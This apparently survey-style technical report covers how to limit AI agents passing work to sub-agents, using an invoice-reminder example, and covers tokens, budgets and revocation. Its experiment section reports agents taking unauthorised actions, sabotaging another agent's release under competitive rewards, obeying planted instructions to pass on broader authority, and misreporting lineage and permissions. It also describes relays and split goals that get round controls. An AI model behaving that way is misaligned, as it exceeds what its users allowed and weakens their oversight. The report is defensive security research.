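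Meta-permissions might also help with an agent whose only job is to assign work. Under DelegateGuard's rule, a coordinator has to hold every power it hands out, even if it never uses that power itself. A system could instead compare the child's grant with a list of what the coordinator may grant, provided someone with the necessary authority wrote the list. An attacker who took over the coordinator could still misuse the list, but couldn't, for example, make payments directly.

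Lee and Lee let the data's owner set a similar limit on sub-agents, which covers actions and duties as well as data, purpose and depth. It ranks actions from reading a document's metadata, through reading its fields, to reading the whole document. Sub-agents that work on the certificate of origin may go no further than reading fields. The duties to anonymise identities and to record where data came from pass down the chain, and no agent can remove them.

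A sub-agent's authority then has to fit within both what its parent holds and what the owner allows. If one customer's contract barred outside firms from seeing its account, A could send C at most 39 letters, whatever Mara had agreed to. A drawback of the ceiling is that an owner who wants to cut off one sub-agent has to amend the agreement, because revoking it stops the whole chain.

### Mara's grant, written out

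With these terms, Mara's instruction might become the following grant.

| Term | Grant to A |
|---|---|
| A's own task | Read the 40 invoices, email reminders to the customers' addresses on file, spend up to €200 on services |
| Redelegation | Allowed for drafting and translation, but not for choosing which customers to chase |
| Recipients | B for drafting; B or an outside company for translation |
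| Operations that A may pass on | Read, draft, translate and pay for translation, but not send reminders |
| Data that A may pass on | Names, amounts and due dates to B; outside the company, only letters with codes in place of names and addresses |
| Purpose | Payment reminders for these invoices |
| Depth | 2 |
| Expiry | 17:00, or when the last reminder goes out, if sooner |
| Approval | None for B; Mara confirms each outside company before it receives anything |
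| Reporting | A records each handoff before making it and sends Mara the full list with the last reminder |
| Onward grants | B may pass on translation, payment for it and the coded letters; C may pass on nothing |

At 10:00, A asks B to draft the reminders and sends it the names, amounts and due dates, with a depth of 1 and an expiry time of 16:00. The handoff is authorised because B is a permitted recipient, the data and operations are on the list, the depth is lower than A's, the expiry time is earlier than A's, and A has recorded the handoff.

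B asks C to translate twelve letters. Mara has confirmed C, and B sets C's depth to 0, but B leaves the customers' names in the text. The handoff is unauthorised because B may read the names but may not pass them outside the company. Comparing C's access with B's would not reveal the problem, because C would receive less than B holds. B can replace the names with codes and ask again.

**C asks another agent, D, to proofread two of the coded letters.** C's depth is 0, so the request is unauthorised even though D would see very little. C's operator might regard proofreading as an ordinary part of translation, which is a good reason to tell the operator about the limit before C starts. If Mara doesn't mind C delegating the proofreading, she can issue a grant with a greater depth.

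### Two allowances of €200

The grant still has a serious gap because it limits what each agent can spend, but not what they can spend in total. Suppose A has €200 to spend on translation and engages both B and C, giving each a €200 limit. Neither limit is higher than A's, so both are allowed, but B and C can now spend €400 between them. If A also spends its own €200, the total reaches €600.

Checking each grant separately works for permissions that do not get used up, such as permission to read an invoice. It is not enough for permission to spend money because, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, two child agents can hold the same narrow scope when only one of them may spend the last unit of a budget.

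*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' resources, requires that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent's. Its rule is Σ*b*ᵢ ≤ *B*, where *b*ᵢ is each child's budget and *B* is the parent's. With a budget of €200, agent A could give agent B €120 and agent C €80. But then A would have nothing left for itself, and the formula does not include A's own spending.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) therefore requires the parent's budget to cover its direct costs as well. If A spends €30, it can give B and C at most €170 in total. The proof starts with agents that have no children and keep within their own budgets, then works upwards. If every child and everything below it stays within the child's budget, the parent's total stays within the parent's budget too. An agent that fails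 and retries draws on the same budget.

An agent can exceed its budget even when budgets are allocated correctly. In a test of *Agent Contracts*, the budgets given to three agents never added up to more than the total in 50 trials, but one agent used 56,000 tokens (small units of text) against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. Zhu and Wang note that a single call can exceed a budget before anyone knows what it cost. In their design, software reserves the maximum charge before the call.

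In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), each child agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so it can't start again from zero. But the proof compares each agent with its parent, and doesn't by itself limit what two siblings use at the same time.

Mara could split the money in advance or let the agents draw on a common fund. Splitting is safe but can be wasteful, since B may leave €80 unspent while C runs out. A common fund avoids this but needs a shared record. Zhu and Wang prove that agents that have lost contact with one another can't all keep access to the same unallocated money without a risk of spending it twice. If B and C lose contact, each needs its own allocation or has to wait until the connection returns.

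Even a correct split can fail when a message gets lost. Suppose B and C have €100 each. C makes a €100 payment, but the confirmation never reaches A. A's software treats C as failed and reassigns C's €100 to B, which spends €200. C's payment then goes through, bringing the total to €300.

Zhu and Wang would keep C's €100 out of use until a receipt arrives, until there is proof that the payment didn't happen, or until the system writes the money off for good. The passing of time alone never releases it. Their accounts must always satisfy this equation:

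available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is "quarantined" when it belongs to a payment whose outcome is not yet known. After the lost confirmation, B has €100 available and C's €100 is in quarantine, so the total is still €200. The drawback is that a French reminder may go unsent for lack of money even though the quarantined €100 was never spent.

*FactGate* (2026), a gateway through which agents request data, sets a shared limit on information. All the agents below the first grant share one ledger, so adding a sub-agent doesn't increase the allowance. A fact counts only once, even if both parent and child request it. The ledger therefore measures how much the agents have learned together, not how many companies hold the information. If C requested a name that A had already read, the request would use none of the allowance, although this is the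 disclosure that worries Mara.

The spending term in Mara's grant should therefore read "€200 in total, including anything spent by agents that A or its helpers bring in".

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent that may read confidential documents and may email outsiders can email the documents to outsiders without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's grants include a list of combinations of actions that must not occur in the same session. A combination can be a pair of actions or a longer sequence, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and sending the file to a colleague. An agent that passes on a grant cannot add to the permitted resources, actions or classes of data, and cannot remove any prohibited combination. Software outside the model keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination.

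Mara's job shows why such lists are hard to write. Every reminder requires A to read an invoice and email somebody outside the company. Muruaga lets the declared task lift a prohibition on a particular pair before the session starts. But the prohibition then no longer protects the invoices, and Mara has to rely on the list of 40 addresses.

The method also works only if somebody has thought of every dangerous combination. A rule against reading and sending in the same session would not stop an agent from reading in one session and sending in the next. If the software classifies both saving a draft and posting on a public website as "writing", it can't prohibit posting without also prohibiting drafts.

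The whole task is even harder to see when several agents divide the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people can split a harmful objective into parts that each look harmless, so the intent is apparent only when the results are combined. Lee and Lee's ceiling does not address this problem. They think it is probably the most important threat to their design, because a planning agent's job is to break goals into permitted steps.

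### Stating the purpose

Purpose is the hardest of the nine terms to write in a form that software can check. DelegateGuard compares labels, so "reminders/rank-by-bankruptcy-risk" would count as part of "reminders" if an agent could get that label accepted. Tran-Truong and colleagues reply that a misleading purpose gives an agent no extra data or destinations, because the program checks those separately. Those checks are a good safeguard against leaks, but B could still rank customers using the data it already has.

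Other designs give the purpose term a smaller role. Mandato copies a declared purpose into every log entry, which helps an auditor afterwards. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that restricts the tools available for that request. According to the paper, the certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

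A grant can be more exact by specifying which facts may influence what an agent discloses. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Mara might similarly want the tone of a reminder to depend on the amount and the delay, but not on a note in the file about the customer's illness.

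A breach of this rule would show only if two cases with the same amount and delay got different letters because of the note, so one firm letter wouldn't reveal it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. They also acknowledge that deciding which facts may matter and which differences count can take substantial human judgement.

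Mara is unlikely to write such a definition herself. A model could draft the grant from her instruction, but if A did so, it would be drafting its own limits. A person should therefore approve the draft before it takes effect, as in Lee and Lee's system.

Mara can check 40 addresses and a sum of money more easily than a definition of "reminder". It would also help to list the uses she doesn't want, as some older purpose-based systems do. B's operator might not realise from "payment reminders" that ranking customers isn't allowed, but would almost certainly realise it from "not for assessing creditworthiness".

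## How redelegation authority is carried and checked in software

Mara's written grant limits B and C in practice only if a program checks it before they act. Suppose her company keeps the reminders in a letter store, a service that hands out one letter at a time. B has put twelve coded letters there for translation, Mara has confirmed C, and at 11:00 C asks the store for letter 7. The store is the checkpoint, which means it allows or refuses the request.

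The store can check different things depending on how C got its credential. A may have copied its login to B, which copied it to C. A central token service may have issued each agent its own token, a piece of data that software accepts as proof of permission. Or each agent may have written the next agent a token with narrower permissions.

| Event | Copied credential | Token service | Derived token |
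|---|---|---|---|
| A hands drafting to B | No check | The service receives A's token and B's identity | No check; A signs a token for B |
| B hands translation to C | No check | The service receives B's token and C's identity | No check; B signs a token for C |
| C asks for letter 7 | The store receives A's login | The store receives a token for Mara that names C as the current actor and lists B and A as earlier ones | The store receives three linked tokens and C's signature on the request |

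### Copying the credential

Copying takes the least work, because A only has to include its login in the message to B. The resulting problem is that an agent passes its authority unchanged to every sub-agent it delegates to, as Niyikiza (2026), an engineer at the company Tenuo, described when announcing a possible remedy.

At 11:00 the store receives a valid login that belongs to A. A is allowed to read letters, so the store returns letter 7 and logs the access as A's. The store can't detect the handoff, so it can't apply Mara's rules on recipients or depth. C's operator can also open the mailbox and spend the €200, because A's login permits both. To cut C off, the company would have to change A's login, which would stop A and B too.

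*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) proposes wrapping the underlying credentials so that agents never hold them. An agent then couldn't copy the credentials, but it could still make requests on somebody else's behalf.

### Asking a token service

OAuth is a widely used framework that gives one program limited access to a service on a person's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it to cases where one service has to call another. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. A program sends the token service a token it has received and gets back a different one, perhaps with fewer rights.

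When C needs a token, it sends the service the token it got from B. This is the "subject token", and it identifies Mara, the person C is acting for. C can also send an "actor token", which identifies C itself. The service can then issue a token that names both. If C sends no actor token, the new token identifies only Mara. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the store can't distinguish C from Mara within the rights the token grants.

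In simplified form, a token that names everybody might contain these entries, which engineers call claims:

```
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "letters.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
    }
  }
}
```

Here the top-level "sub" identifies the subject, and the outermost "act" identifies the agent now acting. Each nested "act" identifies an earlier agent, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest.

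The standard bars the store from comparing this record with Mara's limits when it decides on access. Whoever consumes the token must base that decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose C brings in D although C's depth is 0, and the service issues D a token. The record now has four names, one too many, but the store may consider only whether D can read letters for Mara.

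The record is also limited as evidence. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record identifies each actor but omits the limits that applied at each handoff. The server also writes the record without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. If B had stolen A's token and exchanged it, the record could look the same as if A had handed it over. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path over several exchanges, so one server might keep A's name while another drops it.

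Any limit on the chain therefore has to take effect when the service issues a token. The "may_act" claim can help. A token for Mara can name B under "may_act", and when B requests its own token, the service can use that entry to decide whether B may act for her. An agent that Mara hasn't approved would get no token.

A "may_act" entry only identifies a party. Jones and colleagues explain that an expiry time or an intended audience has no meaning inside it, so the entry can't express "B, for drafting, until 16:00". The standard also doesn't determine whether B's new token should name C in turn, so the company has to settle that in the service's own policy.

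The service can decide afresh at every handoff, which helps because the authority an agent can use at a given moment can differ from what its grant confers. A's grant runs until 17:00, but if Mara cancels the job at 15:00, the service can refuse B a token at 15:05. It can also refuse if the €200 has run out. For each decision, the service must check Mara's current grant. If it only confirms that C is asking for less than B holds, it repeats the attenuation check and can miss a recipient she has barred.

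The service can also issue tokens with narrow permissions and short lifetimes. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the new token works at one backend service for 60 seconds. They warn against requesting several permissions for several services at once, because the resulting token covers every combination. If B needs to read invoices and write letters, a single token for both tasks would also let it write invoices and read letters.

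These benefits require a call to the service at every handoff, and nobody can redelegate while it is down. C's operator also has to work with a service that Mara's company runs. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that engineers designed existing token systems for few handoffs within a single trust domain, such as one company's network.

### Deriving a narrower token

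*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) and *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) would both let an agent write the next agent's token itself. The latest version of the first dates from June, and the second dates from September. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months, and neither is a standard. Asor intends the two to converge.

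In both drafts, each agent has a private key for signing and a public key with which anyone can check the signature. Under Niyikiza's version, Mara's job would go like this:

1. The company's server gives A a root token. It lists the tools that A may call and the values it may use, and it contains A's public key, an expiry time of 17:00, a depth of 0 and a maximum depth of 2.
2. A writes a token for B with fewer tools, an expiry time of 16:00 and a depth of 1. A adds B's public key and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its own token, then signs the result with its private key.
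3. B writes a token for C in the same way. This one has a depth of 2 and covers only the tool for reading letters, and only the twelve coded letters.
4. C asks for letter 7. It sends the store all three tokens and a fresh statement, signed with C's private key, that names the tool and the letter.
5. The store confirms that the company signed A's token, A signed B's and B signed C's. It checks every hash, depth and expiry time, and confirms that no token permits more than the one above it. Finally, it checks that C's token covers letter 7 and that C's signature matches the request. If any check fails, it refuses.

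A and B can each hand work on without contacting the server, and the store needs only the company's public key to check the chain.

The hashes prevent someone from presenting a token under the wrong grant. Suppose Mara has also given A a grant for sending annual statements, with similar permissions. Without the hash, someone could present B's token as if it came from that grant, and every signature would still be valid. The request would then appear to be part of the annual statements job, and cancelling the reminders might not stop it.

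The store also refuses anything that a restricted tool's entry doesn't list. If A's token lists permitted values for the "to" field of an email but doesn't mention "cc", the store's counterpart at the mail server must reject a message with a "cc" address. Earlier designs had trouble deciding which of two permissions is smaller. Niyikiza's design addresses this with nine basic kinds of restriction, such as a range or a list of values, and rejects any pair that has no comparison rule. Formal verification of these rules is still in progress.

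Both drafts call the maximum depth "del_max_depth", but they count depth differently. Niyikiza's draft lets a token's depth equal the maximum, so a value of 2 is enough for C. Asor's requires the last token's depth to be below the maximum, so the company would have to write 3. An engineer who used that 3 in Niyikiza's system would let C bring in D.

Asor's verification steps also compare the chain's length only with the maximum in the root token. Suppose the root allows five tokens, and B sets a lower maximum in C's token so that C can't delegate. Read literally, the steps would still accept a token from C to D, provided D's maximum was no higher than C's. Niyikiza's steps check the maximum at every link and would reject C's token to D.

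### What the drafts leave out of Mara's grant

Under Niyikiza's draft, any agent with depth left may pass on anything in its token. Mara wants A to send reminders but not to let others send them, and a single token can't set that limit for sending alone. The company could give A two tokens, one for sending with a maximum depth of 0 and one for drafting and translation with a maximum of 2. The March version had a separate kind of token that let its holder pass on the use of tools but not call them itself, but Niyikiza dropped it in June.

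The draft has no term for permitted recipients either. A can put any public key into B's token. The chain proves which key signed each link but not who controls that key, which Niyikiza leaves the company to establish. The basic checks don't cover human approval, so the store would need its own list of the translation companies that Mara has confirmed. The token can cap each payment at €200 but can't limit how often an agent uses a tool, so the company would still need a shared spending record to stop A from making three such payments.

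The chain could reveal information Mara wants to keep inside the company. Niyikiza's tokens are signed but not encrypted. If A's token lists the 40 customers' email addresses as permitted values, and C has to present the whole chain, C's operator can read every address. Coding the letters would then achieve little. The company could instead put customer numbers in the token and have its mail server look up the addresses.

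C also holds still-valid copies of the broader tokens above its own in the chain. Neil (2026), replying to Niyikiza on the mailing list, asked what would prevent an agent at the end of the chain from sending a parent token back to an agent higher up. At a checkpoint that follows the draft, C can't use A's token because it can't sign with A's private key. But the draft doesn't define how agents exchange tokens. If B accepted A's token from C without asking for a signature, the problem Neil describes could arise.

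### Settings in a product

Companies can restrict handoffs through the settings of a product that runs agents, without waiting for a new token format. ClickHouse's *Subagents* describes such settings for a beta feature in the database company's agent builder. Whoever configures a parent agent picks up to ten other agents it may delegate to. A separate switch determines whether the agent may start copies of itself. The delegation chain can extend at most five hops from the root agent, and a single run can load at most 50 different sub-agents.

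Mara's company could put only B on A's list and turn self-copying off. A would then have no built-in way to hand the drafting to anyone else. The list covers the recipient term, which Niyikiza's draft lacks, and the self-copying switch deals with copies explicitly. The cap of 50 also limits how widely a job can spread, whereas Asor's token format limits only the length of a chain, so a parent can delegate to any number of children.

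But each parent has its own list, so if somebody in marketing puts C on B's list, A's settings don't prevent B from calling C. Five hops is also far more than Mara's two. A sub-agent runs with its own tools, so the list doesn't ensure that B can do less than A. The documentation describes no setting for the purpose of a handoff or for when the permission to delegate ends.

The parent receives only the sub-agent's final answer, not its intermediate steps. This saves space in A's context, but A wouldn't learn from a finished letter that B had used C. The software also checks that a sub-agent is visible to the user who runs the parent, and silently skips it if it isn't. Mara might then get 28 reminders instead of 40, with no message explaining that the translator was unavailable.

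### Relaying a request

All these controls act when an agent presents a credential or calls another agent through the product. B can get C's help without giving C any credential. For example, B reads letter 7 under its own name, pastes the text into a message to C and saves the translation as its own work. The store receives a proper request from B and nothing from C. C can in effect use all of B's permissions for as long as B does whatever C asks.

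A maximum depth that stops at B would make the store refuse a token from B to C, but it wouldn't prevent this exchange. If Mara hasn't allowed B to use C, the handoff is unauthorised even though every check succeeds.

When B relays C's requests, it acts like the signing service that Ellison and colleagues mention in their account of the debate over SPKI certificates. Their group replied that people would guard their keys, but that doesn't help here because B never gives its key away.

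*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that capability systems can confine authority. Where programs can create other programs, confinement also requires that one program can pass authority to another only if it already has access to that other program. Applied to agents, this means controlling which agents B can contact, as well as which tokens it can issue.

For example, the company could run B on a server that connects only to the letter store, the invoice table and a list of approved agents. B then couldn't relay anything to an unknown translation service. The restriction would fail if B could browse the open web or email anyone. It would also do little to stop B from sending C a forbidden request if B were allowed to contact C for another reason, because permitted requests would use the same connection.

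The company can then limit what travels over that connection. A program like DelegateGuard could block any letter containing names from being sent to C, whichever agent asked for it. A narrow token still helps, because C can get no more through B than B can get for itself. If B can read only the coded letters, it can relay only those to C.

Records can expose a relay that the other controls allow. Suppose the log shows B reading letter 7 at 11:00, sending C a message of the same length at 11:01 and saving a French version at 11:03. An auditor could reasonably ask B's operator about this, and a bill from C would remove most of the doubt. But someone has to check the records, and the store's own log wouldn't be enough because it contains only B's half of the exchange.

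A relay is also easier to stop than a copied login. When the company shuts B down, C loses its access to the store, whereas C could carry on if B had given it a copy of A's login. These are good reasons to enforce a depth limit even though a determined agent can get around it.

### Expiry

Under both drafts, no token can outlast the one above it. A's token ends at 17:00, so B's and C's must end by then. Niyikiza recommends that systems accept no lifetime longer than 90 days, and that lifetimes be much shorter in practice. Asor recommends seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain.

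Token Exchange provides no such guarantee. The old token's expiry time may influence the new one's, but the standard doesn't require it to. The service can also issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens later. Jones and colleagues say an exchange will typically not produce one, but they allow it when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped working. A company that wants B's authority to end with A's should configure its service never to issue refresh tokens in an exchange.

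### Revocation that reaches every descendant

Suppose Mara cancels the whole job at 15:00. If the agents share A's login, changing it stops all of them. With Token Exchange, revoking A's token doesn't by itself affect the tokens that B and C already hold, because the standard treats each exchange as a one-time event with no tight link between the two tokens. A company can pass revocations on, but has to build that into its own service. Until it does, C can keep using its old token even after the service stops issuing new ones.

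Chained tokens make it easier to revoke every descendant's authority, because C has to present A's and B's tokens along with its own. Under Asor's draft, each token can refer to a published status list, and the store refuses the request if the list shows that any token in the chain has been revoked. Revoking A's token therefore also stops B and C, while A and B can continue if only C's token is revoked.

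The reference to a status list is optional, and the store may use a saved copy of the list. If the store fetches a new copy every ten minutes and last did so at 14:59, C can read letters until 15:09. Asor recommends short lifetimes to reduce this risk, but a short lifetime for C's token alone may not help. B can keep writing new tokens for C without the server until B learns of the cancellation or its own token expires, so A's and B's tokens would need short lifetimes too.

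Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and describes its loss as inherent in checking tokens without a server. A companion document may later define a form of revocation that applies to all descendants of a token but not to unrelated grants. A company that can't accept any delay in revocation could put a server back into the process. Asor allows for an online service that immediately refuses a revoked token or its descendants, though the store would still have to check the chain.

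### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping an agent does not by itself revoke its authority. If an administrator stops A at 15:00 and nobody revokes A's token, B can keep reading letters until 16:00, because the store can check A's signature on B's token whether or not A is running.

Revoking A's token would cut off B's access to the letter store, but it wouldn't stop B from running. B could go on drafting with the names and amounts it already had, and it could send them to any agent it could still contact. The company therefore needs a record of which agents each agent has started, so that it can shut them all down. It could also make every helper stop unless a supervising program renews its permission to run every few minutes. This would also stop helpers missing from the record, as long as they run on the company's own servers.

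C runs on another company's machines. Mara's company can block C's access to the store, but it has to ask C's operator to stop the translation and delete the letters.

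## What experiments have measured

Controls on redelegation are worth adding only if agents do pass work on without permission and the controls stop them. Between them, six studies from 2026 measured how often agents exceed their instructions, how well the records of a delegation chain survive, and how reliably software blocks forbidden actions. None of the six separately measures handoffs made without authority to redelegate, although some come close.

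### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instruction. They expanded these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task has a list, hidden from the agent, of the actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the listed action is posting on the forum from the user's account.

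The test software didn't block the listed actions, so agents had to restrain themselves. Every task could be finished using only authorised actions. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), which made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether each run contained a listed action, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

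Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. The rate was nearly the same, at 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task. Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely lowered the rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, an attacker had planted a command or a forged approval. In the other, the agent faced an ordinary difficulty, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that took longer than a forbidden shortcut. Agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs with an ordinary difficulty and 17.6% of runs with an attack. If handoffs follow the same pattern, Mara should worry at least as much about agent A bringing in B because 17:00 is approaching as about agent A doing so because a customer's email tells it to.

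Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower breach rate than those that didn't, 14.0% against 21.6%. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents breaches, because an agent may be more likely to ask in situations where it would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user was also always available, whereas a real user may be in a meeting.

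The benchmark measures whether one agent stays within its own task, which is close to redelegation but distinct from it. It counts only the actions listed for each task, so it would miss an agent quietly bringing in a helper unless that action was listed. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures after long chains of delegation may not appear.

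### When an agent interferes with another's work

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put two agents in one system and tested when one would interfere with the other. Both ran on the same model, and each had to prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. A written record assigned one release to each agent, but the software let either agent cancel or restart the other's work. A program that used no model counted a violation whenever an agent changed something that belonged to the other.

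The main experiment varied whether the agents' rewards were separate or competitive, whether the list of possible actions shown to an agent included interfering with the other release, and whether the agent was told what interfering would achieve. Three models ran 52 times under each of the eight combinations.

When the list left out the interfering action, no agent took it under any combination, although the tool for it was still available. When the list included the action, the number of runs with a violation, out of 52, was as follows.

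| Rewards | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permissions were identical throughout, so they can't explain the differences. When rewards were competitive, stating the effect produced a statistically clear increase for all three models. Competitive rewards without a stated effect produced one only for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

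In this experiment, agents interfered only when the action was listed, but that finding does not hold throughout the paper. In an earlier test, with ten runs per condition in a simulated queue of security incidents, GLM-5 interfered once when the action was not listed, although Kanchi reports no such case in the text. GLM-5 also returned no text in 28–35% of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its runs without interference there may have been failures to respond. By the method Kanchi applies to smaller samples, zero violations in 52 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

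Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. Their stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness (about 88%), and less often about whose work it was (about 28%). This is a reason not to assume that they would also refrain from redelegating without authority, because sabotaging a colleague's release is plainly harmful, while asking B to draft some letters looks helpful even if Mara has forbidden it.

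Neither agent gave the other any work, so Kanchi didn't measure redelegation. But the effect of listing an action suggests that an agent given a list of available helpers may use them more readily than one that can contact the same helpers in the same way but has no list. An experiment on redelegation would have to control for that.

### What survives in the records

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents' own records stay accurate as work passes along a chain. One measure was lineage, the series of dependencies that connects a piece of work to its source. The study counted lineage as complete only if every agent correctly reported which item it had received, whether it had seen the original source, and where its own step came in the sequence of changes. In Mara's case, C would have to report that it received letter 7 from B, that it never saw the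 invoice, and that it translated the letter after B drafted it.

In the delegation-depth comparison, seven teams of models worked in groups of one to sixteen agents. Complete lineage survived in only 178 of 840 runs (21%), although every run finished its task and kept the label identifying where the material came from. A finished task and a correct source label were therefore poor evidence that the record of the steps in between was complete.

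The experiments also measured permission attribution, which is whether an agent correctly reports the permission claimed in a message and how much authority is behind the claim. If a customer writes to A, "You may share my account with anyone you like," B should report this as an outsider's claim, not as permission from Mara. In 132 of the same 840 runs, the final proposal was exact except for an attribution error.

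A second experiment, on new scenarios, tested a simple remedy, which was to explain in the instructions what a correct entry in each field of the record meant. The comparison instructions gave only the type of data that belonged in each field. Lineage was complete in 834 of 840 runs with the explanation, up from 202 of 840 without it. Attribution improved much less. Even with the explanation, at least one agent misreported a permission or its authority in 676 of 840 runs. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 132, because it includes mistakes by any agent in the chain, while the 132 includes only mistakes in the final proposal.

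Software recorded lineage better than models did. When the system logged what each agent received and produced, lineage was complete in all 480 runs with each of four models that checked permissions, and no forbidden action went through. Mara's company would therefore do better to keep its own log than to ask agents A, B and C to describe what they did. If the agents' accounts were its only evidence, many of its verdicts would probably have to be "undetermined".

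The researchers designed the chains, so no agent decided whether to involve another. Complete lineage would show that B gave letter 7 to C, but the company would still need to check Mara's grant to know whether B was allowed to.

### How well the defences held

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a prototype at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The prototype used the A2A communication protocol to handle an invented medical claim. A client's request went through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each message carried proof of who had sent it and separate evidence of the authority inherited from earlier in the chain.

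The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions, including impersonation, altered amounts, expired evidence and reused messages. The one it accepted gave the hospital agent additional authority to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order but did not compare each party's authority with that of the one before, so it could not enforce attenuation. Donno and colleagues note that this tested one component and did not show that an outsider could get through the whole system. In another experiment, a dishonest participant that legitimately held a shared key raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the change.

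One of the 14 rejected conditions was an unauthorised delegation hop, in which an unexpected party appeared in the chain. This resembles B engaging C without permission, but the researchers had fixed the permitted route in advance, and no model chose to add anybody. The test shows that software can compare a declared chain with an expected one. It didn't measure how often agents would add a party, or whether the software would detect one missing from the record.

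The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds on one computer, excluding network time, and increased the message size from about 0.5 to 3.9 kilobytes. The prototype also rejected all 500 repetitions of five of the attacks. Donno and colleagues explain that the repetitions used the same constructed inputs, so this result does not estimate how many real attacks the system would catch.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with 45 attacks on five office workflows and paired each attack with a legitimate version of the task. In a third of the attacks, an agent tried to create a further grant broader than its own. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The researchers describe the test as a check that the program follows its specification, because every attack required something that the grant didn't contain.

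The tests with live models provide more evidence about behaviour. Under planted instructions, two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and they followed nearly all the instructions to create a broader grant. The models tried to pass on authority they didn't have, but an attacker had told them to, and the fault was in how much authority they tried to pass on. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that isn't under attack would pass on a narrow task after its user had told it not to.

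A longer test had 90 runs, half of them attacked. Agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks went through a public comment on a code review, a destination the grant permitted. In a related test, a simpler program that withheld any message containing the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

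These results depend on a correct first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to transmit, blocked every legitimate task. Allowing an extra level of delegation changed neither the number of successful attacks nor the number of blocked tasks, probably because those counts don't include extra handoffs. Under a grant like Mara's, one handoff too many is a breach even if nothing leaks.

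Muruaga evaluated Bounded Agents on 3,154 instances from very different tests, two of which use overlapping material. Only 99 instances concern delegation chains. In these scripted scenarios, which had two to eight handoffs, the software correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. In a separate scripted attack, the software blocked an agent that acted beyond the maximum delegation depth. This attack comes close to testing redelegation authority, but Muruaga wrote the rule, the scenario and the expected answer, and no model chose to make the handoff.

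The larger tests measured what happens when an attacker fully controls an agent's model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into 609 simulated jobs. Without the defence, 75–100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the type of work, and with it none did. The success rate of attempts to manipulate records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In another benchmark, removing one entry from the list of prohibited combinations raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

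### What the defences cost legitimate work

Muruaga also measured how often a live model finished its proper task, using 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them. With refusals, success fell from 68.8% to 50.0% on banking tasks, but only from 59.8% to 55.7% on travel tasks.

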